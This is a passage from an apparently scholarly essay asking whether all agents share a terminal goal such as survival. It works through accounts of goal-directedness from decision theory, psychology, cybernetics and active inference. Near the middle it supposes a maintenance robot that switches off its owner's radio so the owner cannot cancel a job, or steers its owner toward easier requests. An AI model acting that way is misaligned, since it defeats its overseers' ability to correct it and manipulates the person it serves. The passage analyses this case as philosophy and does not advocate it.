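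Each mouse can react only to what the other has already done, so drawing the moves in order removes the loop. We could then treat the second mouse's policy as part of the first mouse's surroundings and calculate a score as before. But the score would hold only as long as the second mouse kept to that policy. If it learned to see through bluffs, walking away from the cheese would stop being a good way to get it, and the first mouse's score for cheese could change before its own behaviour did. This matters for any claim about how agents behave around other agents, such as that they all seek power.

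### Does agency depend on a frame?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend the point about variables to agency as a whole. Under the definition they use, an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. They argue that an observer has to make a choice before applying each condition, and they call the set of choices a reference frame.

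To find the boundary between an agent and its surroundings, we have to decide, for example, whether a stick in someone's hand is part of the person. The source of an action depends on which causes we include in our model. Whether a system adapts depends on which changes we count as adaptation. A thermostat changes its output when the room cools, but the rule it follows never changes.

Abel and colleagues illustrate their argument about goals with a broken thermostat that always sets the room to twenty degrees. We could still say that its goal is to do so. We could even say that a rock has the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. We need some further principle, such as Dennett's test of usefulness, to say that a working thermostat has a meaningful goal and the rock does not. They regard the choice of principle as arbitrary, although they also call for research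 into which ways of choosing a frame are defensible. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work.

They are right that each condition requires a choice, but "arbitrary" is too strong. Suppose the working thermostat and the broken one have both kept their rooms at twenty degrees all winter, and we turn both dials to eighteen. The working thermostat lets its room cool, while the broken one does not. A frame that records only the winter's temperatures cannot distinguish the two devices, but a frame that includes the dial and what happens when someone turns it can. The second frame is better because it lets us predict something the first does not.

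Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence "makes agency a property of perspective rather than of the system itself". They also think behaviour is a poor guide to agency, since the best poker player can lose through bad luck and a thermostat only reacts but seems to have a goal. They would look instead at how a system processes information internally. For a system to be an agent, they require at least that its own activity can change how it transforms information.

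Their objection is right about what the view implies, but the implication is less damaging than it sounds. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and a hundred kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both are objective facts. Similarly, once the variables are fixed, anyone who calculates the mouse's score for cheese will get 0.19. The view would make agency subjective only if there were no reason to prefer one set of variables to another.

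Looking inside a system does not remove the need for a frame either. Kagan and colleagues' classification depends on where a system ends, which they admit is often unclear. A simple thermostat does not change its own rule, but a thermostat together with a householder who reprograms it does. They list on/off thermostats among systems that only react, and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch only on and off, among systems with an internal state. The difference may be whether we count the device's record of its last setting as part of how it processes information.

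### Universal in every reasonable frame

If goals are relative to frames, a claim that every agent has some goal must say which frames it covers. There are two ways to include all the reasonable ones, and they differ in the order of "every" and "some". Let T(a, g, f) mean that agent a has goal g in frame f, and let f range over reasonable frames:

∀f ∀a T(a, g, f), for one and the same g

∀f ∃g ∀a T(a, g, f)

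In the upper line, all agents share one goal that is the same in every frame. In the lower line, the shared goal can differ between frames, and a sufficiently narrow frame can produce one almost automatically. Suppose we record only whether a system gets cheese. As MacDermott and colleagues observe, there are then effectively only three utility functions, which rank getting cheese above, below or equal to not getting it. Every system that scores above zero in this frame must be directed towards cheese or away from it, because the frame includes no other outcome. If we recorded only whether systems survived, survival would look like a universal goal for the same reason.

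The claim on the upper line is more interesting, but it is false if it covers all possible agents. For any candidate goal, we can choose a frame in which a system can also control something unrelated to it. For example, a mouse might have one pair of levers that controls whether it gets cheese and another that controls whether its nest is warm. If it chooses at random between the cheese levers and always picks the lever for warmth, it scores 0 for cheese and 0.69 for warmth, so it has a goal other than cheese. To keep cheese as a universal goal, we would have to call every frame with independent outcomes unreasonable, but these are the frames that best separate one goal from another.

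The claim may also be too demanding for agents that do share a goal. Dennett's test for real patterns gives an objective way to reject frames that don't shorten the description of what a system does. But more than one frame can pass, because, as Dennett points out, one pattern in a person's behaviour does not rule out another. We might predict a politician's decisions equally well by assuming that she wants to help her district or that she wants to be re-elected, using different variables in each case. Neither goal would then appear in every reasonable frame, though both help us predict her.

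It is more practical to choose one frame before looking at the agents and use it for all of them. The frame should include several outcomes that can vary independently, and the agents should face situations in which these outcomes conflict. The claim that all animals now alive seek survival could fail such a test, for example if some parents regularly gave up their lives for their young and survival predicted their choices worse than chance. If the claim passed, survival would be a goal these animals share in this frame. The test would still not show whether an animal wants survival for its own sake if that animal never faces a situation in which survival has stopped being useful.

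## Goals as states stored inside the agent

A score based on behaviour covers only the situations an agent gets into. On another view, a goal is a state inside the agent that represents an outcome and steers the agent towards it. On this view, a mouse searching a maze with no cheese in it still wants cheese, because something in its brain represents cheese and guides the search.

Under this definition, a goal must both represent something and steer something. This rules out a photograph of cheese, which steers nothing, and a riverbed, which steers water to the sea without representing anything. Stored goals should also combine with new information. In an example from Abel and Ho, a runner who wants to avoid injury learns that stretching helps and starts to stretch.

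### When an agent may drop a goal

The computer scientists Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, described stored goals by the conditions under which an agent can drop them. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, sets out their definition in full. An agent x has a persistent goal p if:

- x has the goal that p will be true later;
- x believes that p is false now;
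- x will not drop the goal before it believes either that p is true or that p will never be true.

In symbols, write Gp if x has the goal p, Bp if x believes p, Lp if p is false now but will be true later, and □p if p is always true. Then x has the persistent goal p if

G(Lp) ∧ B(¬p) ∧ [(Bp ∨ B□¬p) before ¬G(Lp)]

Here "a before b" means that if b ever becomes true, a becomes true first. A mouse with a persistent goal of reaching the cheese keeps that goal until it believes it has reached the cheese or never will.

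The third condition solves a puzzle about planning programs, retold in *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020). A program called Dudley learns that a train is about to hit Nell, who is tied to the tracks, and makes a plan to rescue her. Because the plan will work, Dudley concludes that Nell is no longer in danger and deletes the plan. This puts her back in danger, and the cycle starts again. A persistent goal breaks the cycle because it lasts until Dudley believes that Nell is off the tracks, not just that she will be.

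In the technical sense of the symbol G, an agent has the goal p if p is true in every future compatible with what the agent has chosen, each of which the agent believes possible. Every logical truth is therefore a goal of every agent, including the truth that a certain mouse either eats a certain piece of cheese or does not. Such a goal is universal, but nobody could act on it. Persistent goals exclude logical truths, because an agent must believe that a persistent goal is currently false, and a consistent agent cannot believe this of a logical truth. However, they still include things that an agent merely expects. Someone who dreads Monday and never doubts that it will come has, by definition, a persistent goal that it be Monday.

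The computer scientist Munindar Singh found a related problem, which Creel describes. Cohen and Levesque assume that nobody keeps an unachieved goal forever, and an agent can drop a persistent goal only when it believes the goal is achieved or impossible. So if the agent never comes to believe the goal is impossible, and is never wrong about having achieved it, the goal will eventually be achieved. Singh imagined that he had a persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, the German chancellor, be on top of Mount Everest. Under these assumptions, Kohl will get there even if neither he nor Singh tries. Creel responds by weakening the assumptions. The example also shows why a definition of a stored goal must include how the goal leads to action. Cohen and Levesque's separate definition of intention covers more of this, since it requires the agent to be committed to carrying out an action knowingly.

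The definition of a persistent goal also excludes the wish to keep things as they are. An agent that knows it is alive cannot have a persistent goal of being alive, because having that goal would require it to believe it was dead. It could, however, have a persistent goal of being alive in ten years.

### Goals that depend on other goals

Cohen and Levesque also let an agent adopt a goal relative to something else, such as another goal. According to lecture slides by Stone, an agent that has goal p relative to q keeps it unless p is true, p is impossible or q is false. Suppose a man is saving money relative to his goal of buying a boat. If he loses interest in boats, he can stop saving, even though he has not saved enough and still could. The theory therefore represents a goal as instrumental by specifying what would make the agent give it up.

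A goal that is not relative to any other is the theory's nearest equivalent to a terminal goal, but the match is imperfect. A woman might want to swim for its own sake, but only while she believes the sea is warm. Her goal is then relative to a condition, q, without being a means to it. A man might love sailing for its own sake for twenty years and then tire of it, but the theory lets a persistent goal with no q end only when the agent believes it has been achieved or is impossible. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* objects that Cohen and Levesque say little about these other reasons for giving up a goal. It also says the theory is so complicated that one textbook calls it "the road to hell", and that later logics of this kind treat intention as a basic notion instead of building it from goals and beliefs.

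The idea of dependence is useful without the logic. We can test whether an agent wants one thing for the sake of another by taking away the value of the second and seeing whether the agent still pursues the first.

### The devaluation test

In a classic 1981 experiment, the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet. The rats also received another kind without having to press. After the rats had eaten one of the two kinds, the researchers injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill and put them off that kind. For some rats this was the kind they had worked for, and for others it was the free kind. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but no pellets came out.

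The rats pressed the lever less if they had learned to dislike the pellets they had worked for than if they had learned to dislike the free ones. Illness alone cannot explain the difference, because both groups had been ill. Pressing produced nothing during the final test, so the rats could not have learned then that it led to something nasty. They must have remembered which pellet the lever used to deliver and combined this memory with their new dislike. If the sight of the lever had simply triggered pressing, as in a habit, both groups would have pressed equally.

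Adams later found that the amount of training matters. Rats that had earned about 100 pellets pressed less after devaluation, but rats that had earned about 500 carried on pressing. Before devaluation, both groups pressed the lever and ate the pellets, but by this test only the rats with less training were still pressing to get them. So whether a stored goal controls an action can change during an animal's life while the action stays the same.

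The experiment shows that pressing is a means to pellets, but not that pellets are a terminal goal. A rat might want them for their taste, to end its hunger, or both. To find out, an experimenter would have to devalue those outcomes separately, and might eventually run out of ways to do so, since making a rat indifferent to pain, for example, is much harder than spoiling its food.

### Changing what actions do

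The devaluation test changes how much an outcome is worth. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition of agency on changing how actions lead to outcomes. It defines a system as an agent if the system would follow a different policy had its actions affected the world differently. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

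Their main example is a mouse standing on the middle one of three icy squares. It chooses to go left or right. With probability p it goes the way it chose, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

With p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, the chance of getting the cheese is 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70 if the mouse chooses right and 0.30 if it chooses left. If experimenters start usually putting the cheese on the left, so that q = 0.1, and the mouse learns this over many trials, the two chances swap. They also swap if q stays at 0.9 but slipperier ice lowers p to 0.25. In both cases, a mouse that wants cheese will switch to the left, whereas a clockwork mouse built to turn right will keep turning right.

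Kenton and colleagues use similar changes to find out what an agent values for its own sake. Suppose the experimenters hand out cheese by lottery, so the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets any. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to cheese. In general, they disconnect a variable from everything it affects, and they count it as a terminal goal if the agent still adapts its behaviour to changes in how that variable comes about. They also check that the agent stops adapting when its decision has no effects, to make sure it is acting for the sake of a result.

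This test can separate means from ends where maximum entropy goal-directedness cannot. The pseudo-terminal goals theorem assumes that the link between the means and the end stays in place, and here the experimenters break it. However, the result depends on what the model includes. In the model of the icy squares, nothing comes after the cheese, so the cheese counts as terminal by default. If we added hunger to the model and made cheese stop relieving it, a mouse that cared only about its hunger would stop adapting to the position of the cheese. Similarly, if a model included nothing after survival, survival would look terminal for every agent that needed to survive to do something the model left out.

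Kenton and colleagues prove that their method finds the right decisions and terminal goals, but they assume, among other things, that every agent always makes the best choice available, and real mice do not. The method also requires researchers to change how the world works in ways the agent can notice, which is easy in a simulation but often impossible elsewhere.

If someone alters a thermostat's heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, and the room will get colder. The thermostat does not adapt, so by itself it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat many trained programs the same way. A program usually can't adapt once its training is over, but the training process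 would have produced a different program in a different environment.

On this definition, a claim about every agent would cover companies that make thermostats but not the thermostats themselves. It might still cover many programs that no longer learn. For example, if a language model is told that the heater now cools the room and gives different instructions as a result, it has adapted without further training.

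### When the goal is an input

Some programs receive their goals from outside each time they run. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a rule that takes the history so far and a goal, and returns an action. A simple goal is a set of desired situations together with a time limit, such as "in the next step" or "eventually". Simple goals combine into sequences and alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to fix a machine in a series of steps or to find an engineer and report the fault. The length of the longest sequence, n, is the goal's depth.

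The agents they study need not be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Their main theorem is that anyone who knows how such an agent responds to different goals can work out how its environment behaves. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain result, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

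For an event with probability 1/2, a perfect agent that can handle goals of depth 51 reveals the probability to within 0.1. An agent that achieves a quarter of the best possible success rate reveals it equally well if it can handle goals of depth 201.

In the proof, we give the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observe which one it pursues. For example, to find out how slippery a robot's floor is, we can ask the robot either to turn left and then slip at most k times in a hundred attempts to cross the room, or to turn right and then slip more than k times. It will turn right when k is small and left when k is large, and the value of k at which it switches shows roughly how often it expects to slip. Decision theorists measured the value of a holiday in Bangkok in a similar way, but here the experimenter knows the goal and is measuring a belief.

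The experimenter supplies the goals in the theorem, so it does not reveal what any agent wants. Richens and colleagues compare their method with planning, which derives a policy from a goal and a model of the world, and inverse reinforcement learning, which derives a goal from a policy and a model. Their method derives a model from a policy and goals. The result implies that two very capable agents in the same environment will contain similar models of it, even if one makes paperclips and the other destroys them. The agents converge in what they know, provided they can pursue goals over several steps. The researchers prove that an agent that is good only at achieving immediate results need not reveal anything about the environment's probabilities.

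Such an agent's terminal goal could be its current instruction, or it could be to do whatever it is asked. These would lead to different behaviour if its instructions could change. Suppose the maintenance robot is halfway through a repair and can switch off the radio its owner might use to cancel the job. It has a reason to switch the radio off if its terminal goal is to complete the repair, but a reason to leave it on if its terminal goal is to do whatever it is asked. With the latter goal, it might also have a reason to encourage its owner to ask for easier jobs, if it wants a good record of obedience rather than just to obey each request as it comes.

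Richens and colleagues' definition is compatible with either possibility, because it measures the agent's success at one goal at a time, with that goal held fixed. It also allows a third possibility, that the robot would neither protect its instructions nor try to influence them. Its instruction would then be more like a thermostat setting than something the robot wants for its own sake. Even if every robot did what it was asked, the robots would share only the form of a goal, since two owners could ask for opposite things.

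A goal that arrives as an input is easy to find, but many trained systems have no separate part that holds the goal. *Orthogonality is expensive* contrasts programs that plan with a separate world model, planner and reward function, any of which an engineer could replace, with programs whose training adjusts their actions directly to one reward. The second kind takes fewer resources to run because it doesn't have to plan each step or keep information that is irrelevant to its task, but it may do badly if the task changes. The essay places people and most current neural networks between these extremes. The rats that had earned 500 pellets seem to have moved towards the second kind, from working out what to do to repeating what had worked. The question of what terminal goal a system stores may therefore have a clear answer for some systems and only a rough one for others.

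### Reading goals from neural networks

If a network stores a goal, researchers might find it in the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. The usual tool is a probe, a small program that learns to predict some fact about a network from its activations.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to detect whether a system is goal-directed at all. They reasoned that an agent must look further ahead if its rewards are sparse, meaning that only a few situations earn any. They therefore compared how likely a policy π is to come from training on sparse rewards with how likely it is to come from training on rewards spread over many situations:

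G(π) = P(π | sparse) / P(π | dense)

If both kinds of training are equally common, this ratio equals P(sparse | π) / P(dense | π), which a classifier can estimate. If the classifier assigns an 80% probability that a policy came from sparse rewards, the policy scores 0.8/0.2 = 4.

They first tried a simpler version in 10,000 small random environments, each with ten states and four actions. In half of them, they computed the best policy for some reward function, and in the rest they chose a policy at random. The most useful feature for telling the two kinds of policy apart was whether the policy stayed in the same state forever. Random policies did so more often, while optimal ones tended to visit states from which they could reach many others.

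Xu and Rivera then trained copies of Llama 2, an open language model, on school mathematics problems. Training scored the sparse version on only one randomly chosen token, or piece of a word, in each text, and the dense version on every token. They trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart by their activations, then tested it on models trained on a different set of mathematics problems. It rated models trained on one token per text as the most likely to be sparse, those trained on ten as less likely, and those trained on all tokens as the least likely.

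This shows that training leaves traces in a network that a probe can recognise on new data, but it is weak evidence about goals. A mouse whose only reward is at the end of a maze has to act now to get a later reward, but a language model scored on one random token only has to predict that token. The probe may have detected how much feedback each copy received. Even if it did detect goal-directedness, it gives a single number that does not identify the goal.

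Rajcic and Søgaard point out that such probes are trained on examples of goal-directed systems, in the hope that what they learn will generalise. A probe trained only on networks made goal-directed by one method may detect signs of that method instead of goal-directedness. A more recent proposal, *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, calls for using interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from mechanisms that store and stabilise information about them. For example, researchers could alter the activations that seem to represent the cheese's position and see whether the network heads for the new position. If it does, the activations steer the network as well as representing something. If it carries on as before, the probe may have found information that the network contains but does not use, like the photograph of cheese.

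### How finely a stored goal is described

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system does not let us distinguish a goal from a more detailed one. Suppose a probe finds a state that is active whenever a mouse pursues cheddar. That state might represent cheddar, cheese, or food that smells strongly. They also ask whether a mouse that wants cheese with olives, but not cheese alone, wants cheese. Experimenters can rule out some descriptions by offering the mouse cream cheese or a strong-smelling sock, but some conditions will always remain untested.

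Knowing what is inside an agent limits which goals it could have. A thermostat records one temperature on its dial and has no clock, so it cannot store the goal of keeping the room at twenty degrees until 2030. A tennis player who has no idea how long the match has lasted may still want to win within an hour, but an animal with no concept of hours cannot. Behaviour alone cannot rule out any more detailed goal that fits what the agent has done. Knowing what is inside helps most with simple systems, because a person can represent almost any condition, which leaves many possible descriptions of the person's goal.

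The stored state also may not determine what the goal is about. A thermostat dial set to twenty could refer to the temperature of the room or only to that of the sensor. In a greenhouse, the same dial would control the temperature of the greenhouse. To interpret the setting, we have to know how the device is connected to its surroundings and perhaps why someone built it.

### What would count as evidence

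If goals are stored states, whether existing agents share one is an empirical question about what they store. The claim that every possible agent has a certain terminal goal is much harder to defend, because a program that accepts any goal as an input looks like a counterexample. Defending the claim would require showing that every such program also stores another goal that its input cannot replace.

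To show that existing agents share a terminal goal, researchers would first need to find a state in each agent that represents the goal, and then show that changing this state redirects the agent's actions. They would also need to check that the agent still pursues the goal when it no longer helps achieve anything else, since otherwise the goal may be merely instrumental. The agents should have different origins, because a goal shared by a hundred networks trained on the same text may be due more to the text than to their being agents. Researchers should first test the probe they use to detect the goal on systems deliberately built without it, because a probe that finds a survival goal in every agent might also find one in those systems.

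Even a successful search could find a goal that is shared only in form. Two mice with identical brains could each have a state that means "I get the cheese". A probe would find the same state in both, and altering it would have the same effect on both, but "I" would refer to a different mouse in each. To show that the mice also share the goal's content, researchers would have to offer each one a choice in which the other gets the cheese, and see whether it is satisfied.

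## Goals as self-maintenance

A thermostat's dial controls the heating only because the thermostat compares the room's temperature with the setting and acts to reduce the difference. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) bases its definition of purpose on this kind of correction. The essay helped found cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

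### Purpose as the correction of error

On the cybernetic definition, behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else. This normally requires negative feedback, in which signals from the goal reduce the remaining error. A torpedo that homes in on its target has a purpose of its own, but a gun does not, since it can just as well fire at random. Nor does a clock, since its hands are not heading for any final position. A machine with feedback can still miss its target if it overcorrects. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this to people with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely when they lift a glass of water, so that the water spills.

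The definition fits the thermostat better than the paperclip maximiser. "As many paperclips as possible" is not a final condition, so the maximiser has no error that could shrink to zero. The definition also treats reversed goals differently from the definitions based on utility and reward. A device that heats warm rooms and leaves cold ones alone increases errors instead of reducing them, so on this definition it has no goal. A utility function would give it the opposite goal to a thermostat's.

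This does not produce a universal goal, because a system can correct towards any final condition. Two thermostats set to eighteen and twenty degrees have different goals, and a room cannot be at both temperatures at once. Even survival is not a goal of all such systems, since a torpedo destroys itself when it reaches its goal.

### Systems that keep themselves going

A torpedo pursues its target because engineers built it to, and a miss matters to them but not to the torpedo. Some biologists and philosophers therefore hold that a system has goals of its own only if it would fall apart without its own activity.

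*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) requires an agent to be an individual that separates itself from its surroundings, to be a source of activity, and to regulate that activity by its own norms. Gas in a container fails the first condition, because only the container holds it together. A kitten being warmed by its mother fails the second, because the mother is the one acting. The tremors of Parkinson's disease fail the third, because they come from the person but serve none of the person's norms. A bacterium whose metabolism controls how it swims towards food meets all three conditions.

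For simple agents, Barandiaran and colleagues use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably. A norm, unlike a law of nature such as gravity, is something a system can fail to meet. For example, a bacterium can fail to feed itself, and then it stops existing. They quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote of metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal."

Their full definition applies to one coupling at a time, where a coupling is a way in which a system and its environment affect each other, such as feeding or swimming. A system S is an agent for a particular coupling if:

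- S is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one of the others and supports at least one of the others, and would run down if isolated from the network;
- S depends on conditions in its environment;
- S alters the coupling in a way that helps to maintain some of the processes that make up S.

A thermostat is not an agent on this definition, because its dial does not repair its switch and neither part decays when someone separates them. Living things qualify, but the definition does not require life. The processes could be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity or social habits, as long as they sustain one another.

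López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, separate having goals from being an agent. In their account, a system is autonomous if it regenerates the structures that keep it going. It is goal-directed if it also tends to return to conditions in which it can survive, and its most basic goal is "to become and remain a viable unity". To be an agent, it must also anticipate, which means changing how it deals with its surroundings based on what has not yet happened. They think persistence alone is too weak a test, because flames and hurricanes persist without producing and repairing the structures that sustain them. To tell the difference, they propose disabling a structure that seems essential and seeing whether the system restores it without outside help.

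These accounts improve on the cybernetic one by explaining whom a goal belongs to without referring to a designer or observer, and why failure is bad for the system itself. They also seem to provide a universal goal, since every system they count as an agent works to keep itself in existence.

### An aim or a condition

Let A(x) mean that x is an agent, M(x) that x maintains itself, and G(x) that x has its own persistence as a terminal goal. The definition gives the first line below, but a universal goal requires the second:

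∀x (A(x) → M(x))

∀x (A(x) → G(x))

Even if all agents maintain themselves, we need a further premise to conclude that they share a terminal goal, namely that whatever maintains itself has persistence as a terminal goal. This does not follow from the meaning of "maintains itself". An agent might maintain itself only as a means to other goals, just as singers have to breathe, and control their breathing carefully, but do not sing in order to breathe.

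*Resilience and adaptability in self-evidencing systems* (Albarracin and Sakthivadivel, 2025) describes resilience as "the condition under which things exist at all", which is not an aim. Barandiaran and colleagues turn such a condition into an aim by treating norms as goals. This is reasonable for a bacterium, which has no plans that could conflict with its metabolism, although even a bacterium's need to survive may only explain why food is good for it. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that more complex agents would require distinctions between norms, goals, intentions and desires.

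The premise is much less plausible for a paperclip maximiser. Suppose the machine runs its own power stations and makes its own spare parts, so that it is a self-sustaining network. It maintains itself for years because this yields more paperclips, and then it melts itself down to make the last few. Persistence was never its terminal goal, so it satisfies M but not G. Because the definition applies to one coupling at a time, the machine counts as an agent while it makes spare parts, but not when it melts itself down as the final step of the same plan.

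A footnote in *Defining Agency* suggests a reply. A part that regulates the system by a fixed norm, whatever state the rest is in, acts as an external constraint on it. A module that counts paperclips might be such a part, and then making paperclips would be a goal imposed on the agent from outside, as when a householder sets a thermostat to twenty degrees. But this reply would also exclude the commitments of people who keep their promises however tired, frightened or ill they are, and we usually regard such commitments as more truly theirs than their passing moods.

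A person who dies for a cause raises a similar problem. Imagine a prisoner who lets her captors kill her rather than betray her friends. Barandiaran and colleagues allow norms to come from psychological and cultural processes as well as biological ones, so one could fairly say that, until she dies, she is preserving her identity as a loyal friend. But her convictions die with her, and they would probably have lasted longer, in a damaged state, if she had talked. It may be true instead that the resistance movement maintains itself through her, but then the agent that persists is the movement, and the prisoner's own goal was for something other than herself to continue.

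*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) holds that natural selection has directed organisms toward survival, growth and reproduction, and treats all three as aspects of self-production. But reproduction conflicts with survival in Pacific salmon, which swim upriver, spawn once and die. Their offspring carry on the lineage but are different fish, so a salmon that aimed above all at its own persistence would stay in the sea.

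We can say that the prisoner preserves her identity, the salmon its lineage and the bacterium its body, but we choose what counts as persisting in each case only after seeing what the agent did. A defender could make the weaker claim that every agent has persistence as one goal among several, which other goals can outweigh. The salmon and the prisoner fit this claim, since the salmon avoids bears on its way upriver and the prisoner would presumably rather have lived. The paperclip maximiser doesn't, because it values its survival only for the sake of paperclips. Even if the weaker claim were true, each agent would want its own persistence, so their goals would share a form but would not be the same goal.

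The claim also depends on choosing this definition of an agent over its rivals. Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, define an agent as a system that processes information, models its surroundings and uses the model in later interactions. They do not require it to maintain itself, and they think that even a system of four electrons might have enough structure to qualify. The paperclip maximiser is clearly an agent on their definition, and persistence is not a universal goal. *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (2026) tries to extend the biological idea to machines by replacing survival with the more abstract idea of persistence, but does not assume that any present machine meets this standard. So even if all self-maintaining agents want to persist, that may not apply to any existing machine.

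### Surprise and free energy

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle describes self-maintenance in terms of probability. A living thing survives only in a narrow range of conditions, so it must keep returning to them. If we assign high probabilities to the observations it makes in those conditions, staying alive means avoiding improbable observations.

Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, define the surprise of an observation o as

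S(o) = −ln P(o)

Surprise here is a measure of how improbable an observation is, not a feeling. An observation with probability 1 has a surprise of 0, and one with probability 0.01 has a surprise of about 4.6.

Working out P(o) can be difficult because the observation may have many possible causes, and the agent would have to add up its probability under all of them. Suppose a mouse hears a rustle. It thought beforehand that there was a 20% chance of a cat nearby, and otherwise only wind. A cat would cause a rustle with probability 0.9 and the wind with probability 0.1, so

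P(rustle) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

The surprise is −ln 0.26, or 1.35. With only two causes this is easy, but a real animal faces far too many to list. It can instead adopt an approximate belief q about the hidden cause z and calculate the variational free energy:

F = Σ_z q(z) ln [q(z) / P(o, z)]

Here P(o, z) is the probability that the cause is z and the observation is o. Since P(o, z) = P(z | o)P(o), we can split F into two parts:

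F = Σ_z q(z) ln [q(z) / P(z | o)] − ln P(o)

The first part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the belief q is from the correct belief given the evidence. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, so free energy is never less than surprise. If the mouse still thinks a cat is 20% likely after hearing the rustle, F is 1.86. If it thinks a cat and the wind are equally likely, F is 1.43. If it holds the correct belief, a 69% chance of a cat, F is 1.35, which equals the surprise.

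An agent can lower free energy through perception, which improves q, or through action, which changes what it observes. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026), a survey for mathematicians, gives the example of a creature that strongly expects its body temperature to be 37°C. Cold is surprising to it, so it puts on a coat. In this framework, called active inference, a goal is a prediction that the agent works to make true.

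### Any preference can be a prediction

Since preferences can take the form of predictions, it is natural to ask which preferences this allows. For a finite set of observations, it allows all of them. Take any utility function u and define

p(o) = exp(u(o)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(u(o′)) over all observations o′

The division by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

−ln p(o) = ln Z − u(o)

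Z is the same for every observation, so the observation with the highest utility has the lowest surprise. Averaging both sides shows that minimising expected surprise under p is the same as maximising expected utility under u.

For example, suppose a machine may observe zero, one or two paperclips. A maximiser has utility n for n paperclips and a minimiser has utility −n.

| Paperclips observed | Maximiser: probability | Maximiser: surprise | Minimiser: probability | Minimiser: surprise |
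|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 2.41 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 1.41 | 0.24 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 2.41 |

Both machines minimise surprise, but they have opposite goals. "Minimise surprise" therefore gives goals a shared form but lets their content be anything, just as "maximise your own expected utility" does. An agent's preferences need not even favour its survival. Sajid and colleagues describe simulated agents that learn to prefer whatever they usually observe, and note that such an agent may settle where an ordinary reinforcement learner would count the reward as the lowest possible.

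Supporters of the principle may not want this much freedom. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (2025) compares active inference with a version of expected utility theory for agents with limited capacity to process information. It finds that the two give an agent the same preference distribution only if its utility function is linear or if active inference allows each agent its own utility function. The second option seems to conflict with the hope of using physics to derive what agents want.

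### The dark room

The best-known objection to the principle is that an animal that wanted to avoid surprise would find a dark, quiet room and stay there, whereas real animals play and explore. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, discuss the objection as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark).

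Friston replies that surprise depends on both the agent's sensations and its model. A dark room minimises H(s), the average unpredictability of the sensations s alone. The principle concerns H(s | m), their average surprise given the model m, which includes the expectations evolution has built into the animal's body and brain. Suppose a person's model gives darkness a probability of 0.01 at any moment, and a bat's gives it 0.9. Unchanging darkness then has a surprise of 4.6 for the person and 0.11 for the bat, so the person leaves and the bat stays. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* adds that natural selection can build in an aversion to dehydration, which would also drive an animal out of the room.

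This answers the objection, but Thornton argues that it leaves the principle with too little content. If an agent may have any model, its behaviour always minimises surprise under some model, and if it may not, the principle predicts that animals will sit in the dark. He imagines camera robots at a football match that all see a pink blob and all reduce surprise, but act differently because their models differ. One expects images to consist of blobs, so it does nothing. Another expects fine texture, so it wanders off until it finds a tartan flag. A third understands football, realises that the blob is a pink elephant on the pitch, and flees.

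Friston answers that only one model has the lowest average free energy in a given environment, and that evolution or a designer would select it. Clark objects that many kinds of animal live successfully in the same wood, and that the theory does not determine which way of life to judge them by. Friston accepts a deliberate tautology: "Dark-Room agents can only exist if they can exist". But he maintains that the principle also explains how organisms avoid surprise, and in particular why they need to perceive the causes of their sensations.

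Friston is right that the principle does not predict that people will hide in dark rooms. But the question of a universal goal depends on Thornton's point that a creature's wants come from its model, and that the principle alone does not determine what the model contains. If we add that the model must suit a creature that survives, we are treating survival as a result of competition, not as the creature's goal.

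Nave argues in *A Drive to Survive* (2025) that the principle cannot explain purpose because it applies to any stable inanimate system. López-Díaz and Gershenson likewise observe that pendulums, power grids and candles may all fit its descriptions. If a pendulum minimises surprise, then minimising surprise is not enough to give a system a goal.

### Two pictures of an agent

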